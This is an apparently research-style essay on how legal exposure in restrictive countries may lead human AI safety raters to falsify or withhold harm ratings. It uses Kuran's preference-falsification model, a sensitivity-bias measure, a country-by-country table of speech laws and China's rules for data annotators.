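# Legal exposure, self-censorship and preference falsification among AI safety raters

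## What a harm rating records and how it can differ from what the rater believes

AI developers and researchers pay safety raters, or recruit them as volunteers, to judge whether an AI system's output is harmful. A rater reads a chatbot's answer or looks at a generated image and records a judgment, called a harm rating, which is usually yes, no or unsure and sometimes a point on a scale. Developers use harm ratings to train and test models. Some projects now recruit raters in many countries because people in different places disagree about what counts as harmful.

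Some raters live in restrictive jurisdictions, countries whose law or practice punishes people for expressing some views on politics, religion or sexuality. A rater there may privately find a chatbot's remark about religion harmless but mark it as harmful because answering "harmless" could bring trouble. This is preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view other than the one privately held, under perceived pressure. A rater who has a view but answers "unsure" to avoid giving it is engaging in self-censorship. Both look like ordinary ratings in the recorded data. Political scientists have studied such behaviour in opinion surveys for decades, but almost no one has studied it in safety rating, so much of what we can say about raters is inferred from the surveys.

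### The rating task

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which raters assessed the last turn of conversations up to five turns long. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply. Raters first said whether the conversation was comprehensible and its topic familiar. They then answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliations, and breaches of a policy on polarising topics and endorsements. The options were "No" (safe), "Yes" (unsafe) and "Unsure".

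In an invented item of the same kind, a user tells a chatbot that she no longer believes in the religion she grew up in, and asks whether she has to stay in it for her family's sake. The chatbot replies that her beliefs are her own and that nobody can oblige her to keep a faith. The rater must say whether the reply contains harmful content, answering "No" if it is acceptable, "Yes" if it is not, and "Unsure" if they cannot decide. In many countries this is a routine question. Where the law punishes people for leaving or insulting a religion, it may be a sensitive item, meaning one on which some possible rating could be risky for the rater. Here the risky rating is "No", which calls the reply safe.

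Developers mainly use the answers to fine-tune models (train them further on examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe) and to score new ones. In both cases, a single rating can strongly affect the result. Aroyo and colleagues gathered 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India, but they note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If three raters decide a label by majority vote, two who choose the answer that keeps them out of trouble determine the outcome. Some pools are that small. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI risk in several languages and cultures, the raters in Bangladesh were three volunteers who were native Bengali speakers.

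Researchers who compare ratings across countries usually treat them as sincere. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that report both the raters' geographic background and their demographics. Only eight qualified, from 1,062 candidate records. One of the eight has raters in Egypt, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, among other countries. The authors grouped countries into cultural zones, based largely on answers to the World Values Survey, and found that a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings beyond what age, gender and ethnicity could explain. Their simplest model for ratings on a scale is

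H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

where H_ij is the rating that rater i gives to item j, β₀ is the overall average, u_i is that rater's general tendency to rate high or low, v_j is the item's tendency to draw high or low ratings, and ε_ij is what remains. The fuller models add terms for demographics and cultural zone. H_ij is the rating as recorded, though. If raters in one zone reported more harm than they privately saw, the zone term would absorb the excess, and the result would look just like a difference in values.

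### Private and public preference

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Timur Kuran's work on revolutions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including people who led them, because people who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. He called the preference a person conveys to others the public preference, and the position the same person would take in a secret ballot the private preference. Preference falsification is conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. Kuran's 1995 book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines the private preference slightly more broadly, as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures".

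In rating, the private preference is the answer the rater would give if nobody could ever connect it to her, and the public preference is the button she presses. Kuran (1990) made a related point about actions in general in *Private and Public Preferences*. A man who joins a riot shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, a "Yes" shows that the rater preferred to press "Yes", but not necessarily that she found the reply harmful.

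The 1989 paper also contains a small model of the choice. A person with private preference x who declares public preference y gets

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that follow from being known to hold y. N is the utility of integrity, which falls as the distance between x and y grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x runs from 0 (the reply is plainly harmless) to 1 (plainly harmful), and that N = 10 × (1 − |x − y|). A rater at x = 0.1 gets 9 units of integrity from reporting "harmless" and 1 from reporting "harmful", so she loses 8 by falsifying. A rater at x = 0.4 gets 6 and 4, so she loses only 2. If reporting "harmful" adds 5 units of R by keeping raters safe from the authorities, only the rater with the milder opinion switches. Kuran used this feature to explain why the Shah's most convinced supporters stayed with him longest. If the same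 holds for ratings, pressure would distort borderline items more than clear ones, though nobody has tested that on raters.

Kuran left out of the model whatever a person might gain from the political outcome itself, because one individual has a negligible effect on it. A rater who is one of 70 on a conversation has similarly little influence, though one of three has more, so the prospect of improving the chatbot gives her little reason to risk an honest answer. Other parts of the theory fit raters poorly. Kuran's revolutions depend on people seeing how many others have changed sides, which raters who work alone at home cannot see.

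Kuran's model also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone declares for either the government or the opposition. A rater can usually avoid choosing, so she can censor herself without falsifying her judgment. If she thinks "No" and presses "Yes", she puts a false judgment into the data, whereas pressing "Unsure" only withholds her true one. She might also skip the item or turn down the project, and if she turns it down, the dataset contains no trace of her. In the DICES project, raters could choose "Prefer not to answer" for questions about their own demographics but not for the safety questions. A rater who wanted to keep a safety judgment to herself would probably have had to press "Unsure", the same answer given by raters who were undecided.

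### Sensitivity bias

To say how far concealment moves a result, one needs a measure for the group as well as for the individual. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, provided one for surveys. They write D* for a respondent's true value on some yes-or-no matter and D for the value the respondent reports. If the respondent gives no answer, D is missing. The true share of people for whom the answer is yes is π*, the average of D*. The reported share, π, is the average of D among those who answered. Sensitivity bias is the difference that the sensitivity of the question causes between them:

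δ = π − π*

A positive δ means overreporting and a negative δ underreporting.

Take 100 imagined raters and the item about leaving a religion. Forty privately think the reply harmful, so π* is 0.40. Of the sixty who think it harmless, a quarter are afraid to say so. If those fifteen press "Yes", the reported share is 0.55 and δ is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. (Blair and colleagues give a shortcut for overreporting: multiply the share who do not hold the view by the rate at which they falsely claim it, here 0.60 × 0.25.)

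If the same fifteen raters press "Unsure" instead, none of them gives a false verdict, but the result can still be biased, depending on how the project handles those answers. If it drops them, forty of the remaining eighty-five raters have said "Yes", which gives 0.47 and a bias of about 7 points. If it counts "Unsure" as "Yes" out of caution, the bias is 15 points again. If it counts "Unsure" as "No", the bias disappears, because the fifteen believed "No". Published ratings therefore need to keep the unsure answers separate so that readers can work out how self-censorship could have affected the result.

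A δ of zero can hide false answers because it is a net figure, in which ten raters who falsely say "Yes" cancel out ten who falsely say "No". Blair and colleagues point out that the difference between report and truth can vary between subgroups, and that researchers can calculate the bias for each. These subgroup figures are likely to matter more than the total when raters come from several countries.

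Some wrong ratings come from misreading, pressing the wrong button or not paying attention rather than from sensitivity, and Blair and colleagues exclude these errors from δ. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for low-quality work, including some who finished suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. This is a sensible way to filter out careless raters, but it would also remove a frightened rater who had answered "Unsure" throughout.

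### Four conditions for the bias

Blair and colleagues argue that a respondent's answer suffers from sensitivity bias if and only if four conditions hold. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or body that might learn her answer. She believes the referent can work out her answer, exactly or roughly. She believes the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers that she give none. She expects bad consequences for herself or others if she doesn't respond as the referent prefers. All four conditions concern what the respondent believes, so a mistaken belief biases the answer as much as a correct one.

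Imagine the rater with the item about leaving a religion works for a local outsourcing company in a country that punishes insults to the state religion. She thinks the chatbot's reply is harmless. She may not think about the foreign developer who commissioned the ratings. The referent she worries about could instead be the supervisor who checks her work, a relative who can see the screen, or the police. Blair and colleagues list governments and employers among the bodies that respondents may fear, and stress that the likely referents depend on the setting. A rater in a shared office will probably worry about different people than one working on an online platform at home. Suppose this rater thinks of the police.

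The theory also requires her to believe that the police could find out. She logs in under her own name, and the company stores each rating with her account, so she might believe this even if no police officer has ever asked for such records. Such beliefs differ widely even among people who take the same survey. Blair and colleagues show that respondents to the Afrobarometer, an opinion survey in African countries, have very different ideas about who sponsors it. The worry is more reasonable when there are few raters, because each is easier to identify. The *Pluralis* team collected no demographic data from its three volunteers in Bangladesh, partly because doing so could have meant keeping personal information about a small, identifiable group.

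The rater also has to judge which answer the police would want. For this item, she has little doubt that it is "Yes, harmful". But if a chatbot repeats an insult to religion in order to condemn it, she may not know which rating an official would hold against her, and so not know which way to falsify her answer. She might decide that it is safest to give no opinion. Blair and colleagues note that on taboo subjects, responding at all can be sensitive, whatever the answer, and that the bias may then appear as missing answers.

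The remaining condition is that the rater expects an honest rating to bring harm, such as embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence, to her, her family or her colleagues. If she knows of the law but thinks nobody enforces it against people who label text for a living, this condition isn't met, and the theory predicts an honest rating. Blair and colleagues cite a study of vote buying in the Philippines whose author suggested weak enforcement of the law as one possible reason people admitted to the practice fairly freely.

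Removing any one of the four beliefs should remove the bias, so a project can intervene in several places. Having all four may not be enough to produce it. Kuran's integrity term allows for a person who sees the danger, knows which answer is expected and still gives the honest one, and Kuran describes supporters of the Shah who held out at great peril after his fall. It seems safer to treat the four beliefs as necessary for the bias, and to expect that some raters who hold all of them will still report what they think. A rater can also have two referents who want different answers, such as a state that would prefer "Yes" and a client whose guidelines point to "No".

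### Raters without a settled view

Blair and colleagues assume that each respondent has one true value, D*, that exists before anyone asks. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if people have no specific attitude on the matter, even if they would answer when asked. They also set aside cases in which a person has several truths. Kuran similarly takes the private preference as given.

It is often reasonable to assume that people already have an opinion about their confidence in the government, since most adults have thought about the government before an interviewer calls. But a safety rater may meet a conversation unlike anything she has read before, written by someone who was trying to make a chatbot misbehave. In-house experts classed roughly a fifth of the conversations in the smaller DICES set as "debatable" in their degree of harm. A rater who forms an opinion of such a conversation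 in the half-minute before she rates it may have no prior belief (D*) for her rating to misstate, and in that case "Unsure" is an accurate answer.

The harder case is a rater who forms her opinion under pressure. She knows what the law forbids, and a chatbot's reply that comes close to it strikes her as harmful. She may have absorbed the norm and now hold it sincerely, in which case her rating is honest and δ is zero. Or she may have settled on the comfortable reading without noticing. Blair and colleagues accept that misreporting can be unconscious, but they think their theory probably applies only to attitudes that people can report explicitly. For items like this, there may be no definite answer to what the rater really thinks. The notion of a hidden true rating works best where raters plausibly had an opinion already, as many people do about leaving a religion, same-sex relationships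 or the head of state. Restrictive laws also tend to cover these subjects.

### What kinds of evidence exist

In some fields, researchers can check answers against an outside record. Blair and colleagues mention that Americans in early election surveys overreported voting by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that in one meta-analysis 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. No such record exists for a harm rating. Expert labels are no substitute, because they give a specialist's opinion of the conversation rather than the rater's.

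The main substitute is indirect questioning. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so an individual answer doesn't reveal that person's view of the sensitive statement. Blair and colleagues compared the list experiments conducted up to the end of 2017 with direct questions on the same topics and found biases that were typically below 10 percentage points but varied considerably between topics. Those studies asked people about their own votes, prejudices and support for a regime. Raters judge someone else's text, which may feel less revealing, but they give hundreds of these judgments to a company that knows their names. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and applying the survey figures to raters is an inference in either case.

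A more direct method is to ask people whether they falsify their views. Econlib reports that researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan, and that 88% admitted they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did, in order to succeed socially or academically. This suggests that people can feel pressure to falsify without any threat of prosecution. The figure is of little use for measuring how often people falsify, because the question covered anything they had ever done, and they may not have answered it sincerely.

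The evidence on raters is limited. Saakyan and colleagues mention a concern from earlier research that crowd workers with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the highest wages. This suggests that raters' answers respond to incentives, though it concerns how they describe themselves and has no direct bearing on how they judge content. Saakyan and colleagues compare attributes such as age, gender, education and familiarity with language models across the eight datasets, but none of the attributes measures whether a rater felt free to answer.

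No published study appears to measure preference falsification among AI safety raters directly, although one may exist that has gone unnoticed. Blair and colleagues recommend using surveys and focus groups to find out whom respondents have in mind when they answer and what they think those people want. Nobody seems to have done even this groundwork with safety raters in a restrictive jurisdiction.

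## Find out what the law exposes a rater to and which answer it makes safe

Before rating begins, a project can work out where its raters are likely to feel pressure. The simplest tool is a table with a row for each country where raters live and a column for each sensitive topic. It records their legal exposure, which is the real or perceived chance that giving or handling a rating will lead to legal or official trouble. It also helps predict which answer a frightened rater will choose.

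Each cell needs more detail than "blasphemy illegal". It should give the act the law punishes, whether the act has to be public, the maximum penalty, who can start a case, and any evidence of enforcement. The exact act matters because most speech laws target people who publish or declare something, whereas a rater judges text they didn't write. Each cell should also give the date it was checked, because these laws change. Indonesia's new criminal code, for example, took effect in January 2026.

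### Filling in a row: Indonesia

The legal explainer *Article 218 of the New Criminal Code*, from Literasi Hukum, says that Article 218 of Indonesia's new code applies to anyone who publicly attacks the honour or dignity of the president or vice-president. The maximum sentence is three years, down from six in the old code. The Jakarta Post's *Fear of misuse looms as new criminal code takes effect* (2026) adds that a case can now begin only if the affected party files a formal complaint. Deputy law minister Edward Hiariej has emphasised that only specific officials can complain, such as the president, the vice-president and the heads of major state institutions.

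On paper, a prosecution over a harm rating is very unlikely, because the rating isn't public and the president would have to hear of it and complain. But a rater may still fear one. Manila Bulletin's *Indonesia's new penal code takes effect, marking historic break with colonial law* (2026) reports that the code also bans insults to state institutions and the national ideology. The government has issued guidelines to separate criticism from criminal insult, but people challenging the articles in the Constitutional Court argue that the boundary is still unclear, according to MKRI's *Petitioner* (2026), a report from the court's own news service.

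The challengers rely on a 2006 decision in which the same court struck down similar articles. The court reasoned in part that the colonial government had introduced those articles to pursue nationalist leaders who criticised it, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026). The new code reinstates their substance. In May 2026 the court was also hearing a separate petition, in which the law expert Fernando Manullang testified that such offences would tempt presidents to abuse their power (MKRI, *Expert Explains Criminal Offense of Defamation against President and Vice President*, 2026). Anyone filling in this cell should check whether the court has since ruled.

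The penalty in the religion column is heavier. PBS's *Indonesia's new penal code takes effect, marking historic break with colonial law* reports prison sentences of up to five years for deviating from the core teachings of the six officially recognised religions. Spreading communist ideology carries four years. Raters could meet these subjects in a conversation about atheism or an unrecognised sect, or in a student's question about Marx. They are also likely to remember that in 2017, before the new code, a court sentenced Jakarta's governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, to two years in prison for blasphemy over a remark in a speech.

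PBS reports that Indonesian lawmakers dropped a proposed article that would have criminalised gay sex, so a national row for Indonesia would show no ban. But the province of Aceh has its own Islamic criminal code, which punishes gay sex with caning. Aceh therefore needs a separate row, and the project needs to know where in Indonesia its raters live.

The new code has been in force for less than a year, so there is little enforcement to judge it by. EU SEE's *Civil society raises alarm over new criminal laws' effect on enabling environment* describes serious concern about it among civil society groups. This is some evidence that activists, at least, feel legally exposed, but it doesn't show how likely prosecution is.

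### The other countries

The table below uses the same columns for seven countries that supply raters or appear in harm datasets. Indonesia's entries date from 2026. The other entries give the main provisions as of 2025, and a project should check them against the current legal texts before relying on them.

| Country | Insulting religion | Same-sex conduct or its "promotion" | Insulting leaders or the state |
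|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Penal Code, Article 98(f): contempt of religion, six months to five years or a fine | No ban by name, but courts convict people of "habitual debauchery" under Law 10 of 1961, up to three years | Penal Code, Article 179: insulting the president, a fine |
| India | Nyaya Sanhita (criminal code), section 299: deliberately outraging religious feelings, up to three years | Legal between consenting adults since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018 | Section 152: endangering sovereignty or unity, up to life in prison |
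| Indonesia | Deviating from the teachings of recognised religions, up to five years | No national ban; caning in Aceh | Article 218: publicly attacking the president's honour or dignity, up to three years |
| Kenya | Penal Code, section 138: words meant to wound religious feelings, up to one year | Section 162: up to 14 years | In 2017 the High Court struck down the offence of undermining a public officer's authority |
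| Turkey | Penal Code, Article 216(3): publicly degrading religious values in a way that could disturb the peace, six months to one year | No ban | Article 299: insulting the president, one to four years |
| Vietnam | No separate blasphemy offence | No ban | Penal Code, Article 117: making, storing or spreading material against the state, usually five to twelve years |
| China | No separate blasphemy offence | No criminal ban, though officials have censored gay content | Criminal Law, Article 105: inciting subversion, up to five years, or more for ringleaders |

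A country can be restrictive on one topic and fairly relaxed on another. Kenya's harshest penalty in the table is for gay sex, Vietnam's is for opposing the state, and Turkey punishes insults to the president but has no ban on same-sex relations. A single "freedom" score per country would hide these differences and predict the wrong ratings for a project whose items were mostly about one topic.

Enforcement also varies. Turkish prosecutors opened well over 100,000 investigations for insulting the president between 2014 and 2020, so a Turkish rater may well know of someone who was investigated. In Vietnam, a court sentenced the journalist Pham Chi Dung to 15 years under Article 117 in January 2021. Egyptian police arrested dozens of people in 2017 after concertgoers in Cairo raised a rainbow flag. Kenya's High Court upheld the country's ban on gay sex in 2019, but convictions of consenting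 adults appear to be rare. All these examples concern people who spoke, wrote or appeared in public, or whose private lives the police investigated. They show how seriously officials take a topic but are weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who labelled text on it.

A cell with no offence in it can also mislead, by understating the pressure on a rater. A Turkish rater faces no criminal ban on same-sex relations but may have a supervisor or father who would be angry to see her approve of them. The law can also change quickly. In late 2025 a leaked draft bill in Turkey would have made it a crime to promote behaviour contrary to a person's biological sex. The government left that provision out of the bill it sent to parliament, but raters who had read the news might have become more careful anyway.

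Some harm datasets deliberately include items on these laws. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for ten countries including India, Indonesia and Turkey, has a category called "Legal Landmines" that covers insults to rulers, blasphemy, online speech and other legal risks. A language model with web search proposed topics, and two native speakers per country ranked them to choose the final five. A project could use a similar search to draft its own table, but someone would then need to read the laws.

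The procedure also shows how concealment could affect a dataset before anyone rates a chatbot. Choi and colleagues used two annotators per country and discarded any candidate that either one rejected as invalid. An annotator who felt uneasy about a topic involving the president could therefore remove it on her own, and the finished benchmark would show no sign of her discomfort. There is no evidence that this happened, and half of the 20 annotators were co-authors of the paper, who had chosen to take part in the research.

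### Whether the work itself could be an offence

The table shows which opinions are dangerous to express. The project team should check separately whether rating, viewing or storing the material could break the law, because each is a different act.

Rating probably carries the least legal exposure. Indonesia's Article 218 requires a public attack, and a label in a client's database is hard to describe as one. Turkey's Article 299 is broader because an insult doesn't have to be public to be an offence, though publicity is grounds for a longer sentence. Even there, a prosecutor would have to argue that marking somebody else's joke "not harmful" insulted the president. That would be a strained reading of the law, but a worried rater may not recognise it as one.

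The risk grows if the rater also writes. Someone who writes the provocative messages for a project like DICES may have to compose an insult to a prophet or a head of state, so the offending words are her own. Raters who explain their answers in a comment box face a risk somewhere in between, because a comment such as "this is fair criticism of the president" expresses an opinion much more clearly than a "No" does. The table should list the tasks a project gives its raters, since two people working on the same conversation can face different risks.

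Viewing material is seldom an offence under the speech laws in the table, but storing it can be. Vietnam's Article 117 covers storing as well as making and spreading, so a rater with a copy of an anti-government text on her home computer could be at legal risk whichever way she rates it. Projects that use images also have to check pornography laws, which in some countries cover possession.

Sending ratings abroad may also expose a rater to legal risk, particularly in China. CECC's *Governance* (2024), a report by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes criticism that the amended Counterespionage Law leaves "national security" undefined and so creates legal risks for foreign companies and researchers. The amendment also allowed the authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if officials considered them a threat to national security. Chongqing, the first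 locality to pass regulations implementing the law, called for closer supervision of organisations with foreign contacts. Ordinary chatbot ratings are very different from espionage, but a rater who sends a foreign company hundreds of judgments on political conversations might reasonably wonder how an official would describe the work.

Publishing a dataset can expose a rater to risks she didn't face when she did the work. Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, warn that publicly released data may put survey respondents in authoritarian states at risk unless researchers anonymise it carefully. The same warning seems to apply to harm datasets, which often list each rater's answers with her age, gender and country.

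It is not yet known whether police in any of these countries have investigated a rater or content moderator over a judgment made at work. A project should search local news and court records in the local language for such cases, and ask lawyers and labour groups. A single well-known case could frighten many raters. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because raters often sign non-disclosure agreements and a person in trouble may have good reason to keep quiet.

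### China's rules for annotators

China regulates the labelling work itself. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August of that year, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an English text. Article 8 requires companies that use people to label data to write clear labelling rules, check samples of the labels, and train the labellers to be more aware of legal compliance. Article 4 lists what AI services must not produce, including content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

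The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures therefore don't seem to cover a foreign developer that hires Chinese raters for a chatbot unavailable in China, although China's other laws still apply to the raters.

Two national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, add detail. The broader one, GB/T 45654-2025, was translated into English for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). It requires companies to train annotators (the standard's word for people who label data) in the relevant laws and to test them. Only those who pass may label data, and companies can later suspend or revoke their authorisation. At least one reviewer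 must approve each safety label.

The rules for safety labelling should cover 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. Another nine concern discrimination. The list names ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, but not sexual orientation, which could only fall under "other types". So an annotator has an explicit basis for marking an attack on the state as unsafe, but a much weaker one for marking an attack on gay people as unsafe.

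The standard also calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and national image. A neutral or admiring answer about the political system would presumably pass, but a nervous annotator might still mark it as unsafe just because of its subject, which would be stricter than the rules require.

The second standard, GB/T 45674-2025, is specifically about annotation. A commercial listing for the *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) describes it as a recommended standard with chapters on labelling tools, rules, staff and checks. CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2025) contains the full 2024 draft. Its editors had not seen a public full text of the final version by October 2025, so details from the draft may have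 changed.

The draft requires labelling platforms to log what users do in enough detail to trace the history of the data and support an investigation after an incident. If someone corrects a label, the log must show both versions, who made each one and when. Annotators who fail to meet the requirements face suspension or loss of their qualification. If more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch break the rules, the whole batch becomes invalid. CSET notes that "safety" in this draft includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably.

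Under such rules, an annotator who marks criticism of the Party as harmless is more likely to lose work than to go to prison. But she would be right to believe that somebody could trace the label to her, which is one of the four beliefs that sensitivity bias depends on. Her employer would have the log, and Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires companies to explain their labelling rules and provide necessary data to officials who inspect their services, so a promise of confidentiality from her employer may not reassure her much.

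How strictly companies follow the standards is less certain. In its note on GB/T 45654-2025, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models. But companies have a commercial reason to comply, because the standard supports the official process for registering AI services.

### Permission to ask the questions

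A foreign developer or university may need official approval before it collects ratings. In China, the National Bureau of Statistics' *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) covers surveys that a foreign organisation commissions, funds or helps to run, and surveys whose results go to one. It defines a "social investigation" as collecting social information by questionnaire, interview, observation or any other method, unless the purpose is market research.

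Only a licensed institution may carry out such a project, and it needs prior approval for each social investigation. The application must include the contract, the research plan and the questionnaire. Officials normally decide within 20 days but can take another ten. The first page of an approved questionnaire must show the licence and approval numbers and state that participation is voluntary. The measures ban investigations that could endanger national unity, undermine social stability or violate the state's religious policy. CECC's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004) suggests that the provisions on religion were meant to stop people from spreading religion through surveys.

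It is unclear whether rating chatbot replies counts as a social investigation. If raters label text for a training set, the work looks like an ordinary outsourced service. If a researcher asks people in several provinces whether a reply about religion is harmful, records their age and education, and sends the results abroad to compare cultures, the work looks a lot like a survey. The definition is wide enough that a project should ask a Chinese lawyer, who should also confirm that the 2004 text is still current. *How Can I Get China's Foreign-Related Survey License?* (Hao, 2023), a guide from a company that advises foreign businesses, treated the licence as still necessary.

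The penalties fall mainly on whoever runs the survey. A non-profit project without a licence faces a fine of 500 to 1,000 yuan and a commercial one up to 30,000 yuan, and conduct that amounts to a crime can be prosecuted. The measures contain no penalty for giving an honest answer, but they may still influence what people answer. A respondent who sees an official approval number at the top of the page could easily conclude that the government will read her replies. The institution must also keep records and submit to inspections, although it has to protect respondents' privacy. Approval reduces the project's legal risk but may make the ratings less candid. Going without it could expose local staff to legal risk, which no gain in candour would justify.

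Other countries have requirements like China's. Surveys in Egypt need approval from the country's statistics agency, and Kenya and Indonesia require permits for some research. The country table should therefore have a column for research permits, separate from the columns on speech.

### Queer raters where homosexuality is a crime

For some raters, the danger is what a rating might reveal about them. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at the EurIPS conference in 2025, where 16 queer participants with technical backgrounds in AI examined four imagined systems. Four of the participants considered people who label toxic and hateful content. They said that queer annotators in hostile regions can't explain why the work distresses them without risking their safety. They added that where homosexuality is a crime, these workers can't organise,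 report harm linked to their identity or go to court without exposing themselves to prosecution.

Conference attendees raised these concerns while discussing a scenario for half an hour. Pranav and colleagues did not interview annotators in those countries or record the participants' own demographics. The argument still seems plausible, and it affects how to interpret a lack of complaints. If a project in Kenya receives none from gay raters, that may only mean that complaining is dangerous.

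The participants' concern suggests a way that queer annotators could come to give false ratings, though the participants did not discuss this themselves. Suppose a gay rater in Kenya reads a warm reply to a teenager who has just come out. Section 162 punishes sexual acts, so approving of the reply is not an offence. But she may worry that a supervisor will notice how often she marks such replies as harmless and suspect that she is gay, so she might mark a few as harmful to avoid suspicion. A straight colleague who agrees with her has less to hide and might answer honestly. If so, ratings would be most distorted among the raters whose opinions a developer most needs on these items.

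The same participants also explained hostile labels more simply, saying that annotators who hold homophobic views or know little about queer culture build their prejudice or ignorance into the data. They said these annotators might wrongly label content such as drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful. A high harm rating for a reply about gay life could therefore come from fear or from sincere disapproval. The law in the rater's country shows that fear is possible, but not which of the two produced the rating.

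### Finding the safe answer for each item

Once the table is complete, the project can go through its items and predict which answer fear would lead raters to give on each one. It can do this by imagining an official who reads the conversation alongside the rater's answer, and asking what "No, not harmful" would appear to approve of and what "Yes, harmful" would appear to condemn. The safe answer is the one the official would not object to.

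If a rater is asked whether a satirical poem about the president is harmful, answering "No" could look like enjoying the insult, so "Yes" is the safe answer. "Yes" is also safe for a sympathetic AI response about gay life in a country that criminalises gay sex. In both cases, fear leads raters to report harm more often than they see it.

For state propaganda, by contrast, "No" is the safer answer, so fear lowers the share of "Yes" answers. If a chatbot repeats the government's claim that protesters are foreign agents, a rater who answers "Yes, harmful" is in effect accusing the government of spreading something harmful. The same may be true for abuse of gay people, since calling it harmful can look like taking their side. This prediction is weaker because it is hard to find a law that punishes anyone for objecting to abuse, so it depends on raters fearing suspicion or disapproval. If the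 abuse is violent or obscene, "Yes" may be safe.

Some items have no clear safe answer, such as a reply that repeats an insult to religion only to condemn it. When an Indian chatbot insults a minority religion, the criminal code gives the rater a good reason to answer "Yes", but a supervisor prejudiced against that religion might prefer "No". The project should mark such items as unpredictable instead of assigning them a safe answer, and track the share of unsure answers.

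The wording of the question matters too. A rater might be willing to leave a government statement unmarked for harm but have more trouble answering a separate question about misinformation, like the one in DICES. Each combination of conversation and question therefore needs its own prediction.

The shortcut for overreporting from Blair and colleagues can be extended to cover both directions. For item j, let π*_j be the share of raters who privately find the reply harmful. Let a_j be the proportion of the other raters who falsely report "harmful", and b_j the proportion of those who do find it harmful but report "not harmful". If everyone answers yes or no, the bias on that item is

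δ_j = (1 − π*_j) a_j − π*_j b_j

Fear increases a_j when "harmful" is the safe answer, making the bias positive, and increases b_j when "not harmful" is safe, making it negative. The formula also shows that the potential bias is largest where most raters privately hold the risky opinion. If it is risky to call a joke about the president harmless, the bias can reach 90 percentage points when 90% of raters privately think the joke is harmless, but only 10 points when 10% do.

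The table below applies this to 100 imagined raters in a country that punishes both insults to the president and gay sex. The numbers are invented. On each item, a quarter of the raters whose honest answer would be risky give the safe answer instead.

| The chatbot's reply | Safe answer | Privately find it harmful | Switch to the safe answer | Report it as harmful | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
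| A poem mocking the president | "Yes, harmful" | 20 | 20 of the other 80 | 40 | +20 |
| Kind advice to a young man who says he is gay | "Yes, harmful" | 40 | 15 of the other 60 | 55 | +15 |
| A government claim that protesters are foreign agents | "No, not harmful" | 60 | 15 of these 60 | 45 | −15 |
| A post abusing gay people | "No, not harmful" | 80 | 20 of these 80 | 60 | −20 |

The average share of "harmful" ratings is 50% both in private and in the reported data, because the biases cancel out. If raters in a freer country held the same opinions and reported them honestly, their average would also be 50%, and comparing the two countries' averages would show no difference. Yet the reported share for every item is wrong by at least 15 points. Privately, more raters object to the propaganda than to the advice for the young gay man, but in the reported data the advice looks more harmful.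 A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings item by item would teach it to treat the advice as more harmful than the propaganda.

The cancellation also depends on the mix of items. If the dataset had three times as many items like the first two as like the last two, the average bias would be about +9 points, and the country would look more easily offended than it is. With the proportions reversed, it would look more tolerant by the same amount.

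## Separate obedience to the client's guidelines from fear of the law

A rater may give the safe answer to follow the client's instructions rather than out of fear of the law. Most commercial raters work from annotation guidelines, the client's written rules on how to label items, and their income depends on following them. A rater who marks a joke about the president as harmful may be afraid, may sincerely find it harmful, or may be applying a rule against insulting public figures, and the recorded answer is the same in each case.

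### How an outsourced rating comes about

The client, usually an AI developer, writes the guidelines and often leaves the hiring to another company. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect rating data, quotes a 2024 statement by Anthropic that it uses several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Some of these companies are online platforms that pay independent contractors by the task, and others are outsourcing companies with offices, shifts and supervisors. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the Aapti Institute for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes both kinds and notes that several layers of subcontractors can leave workers unsure who is responsible for their wages or complaints.

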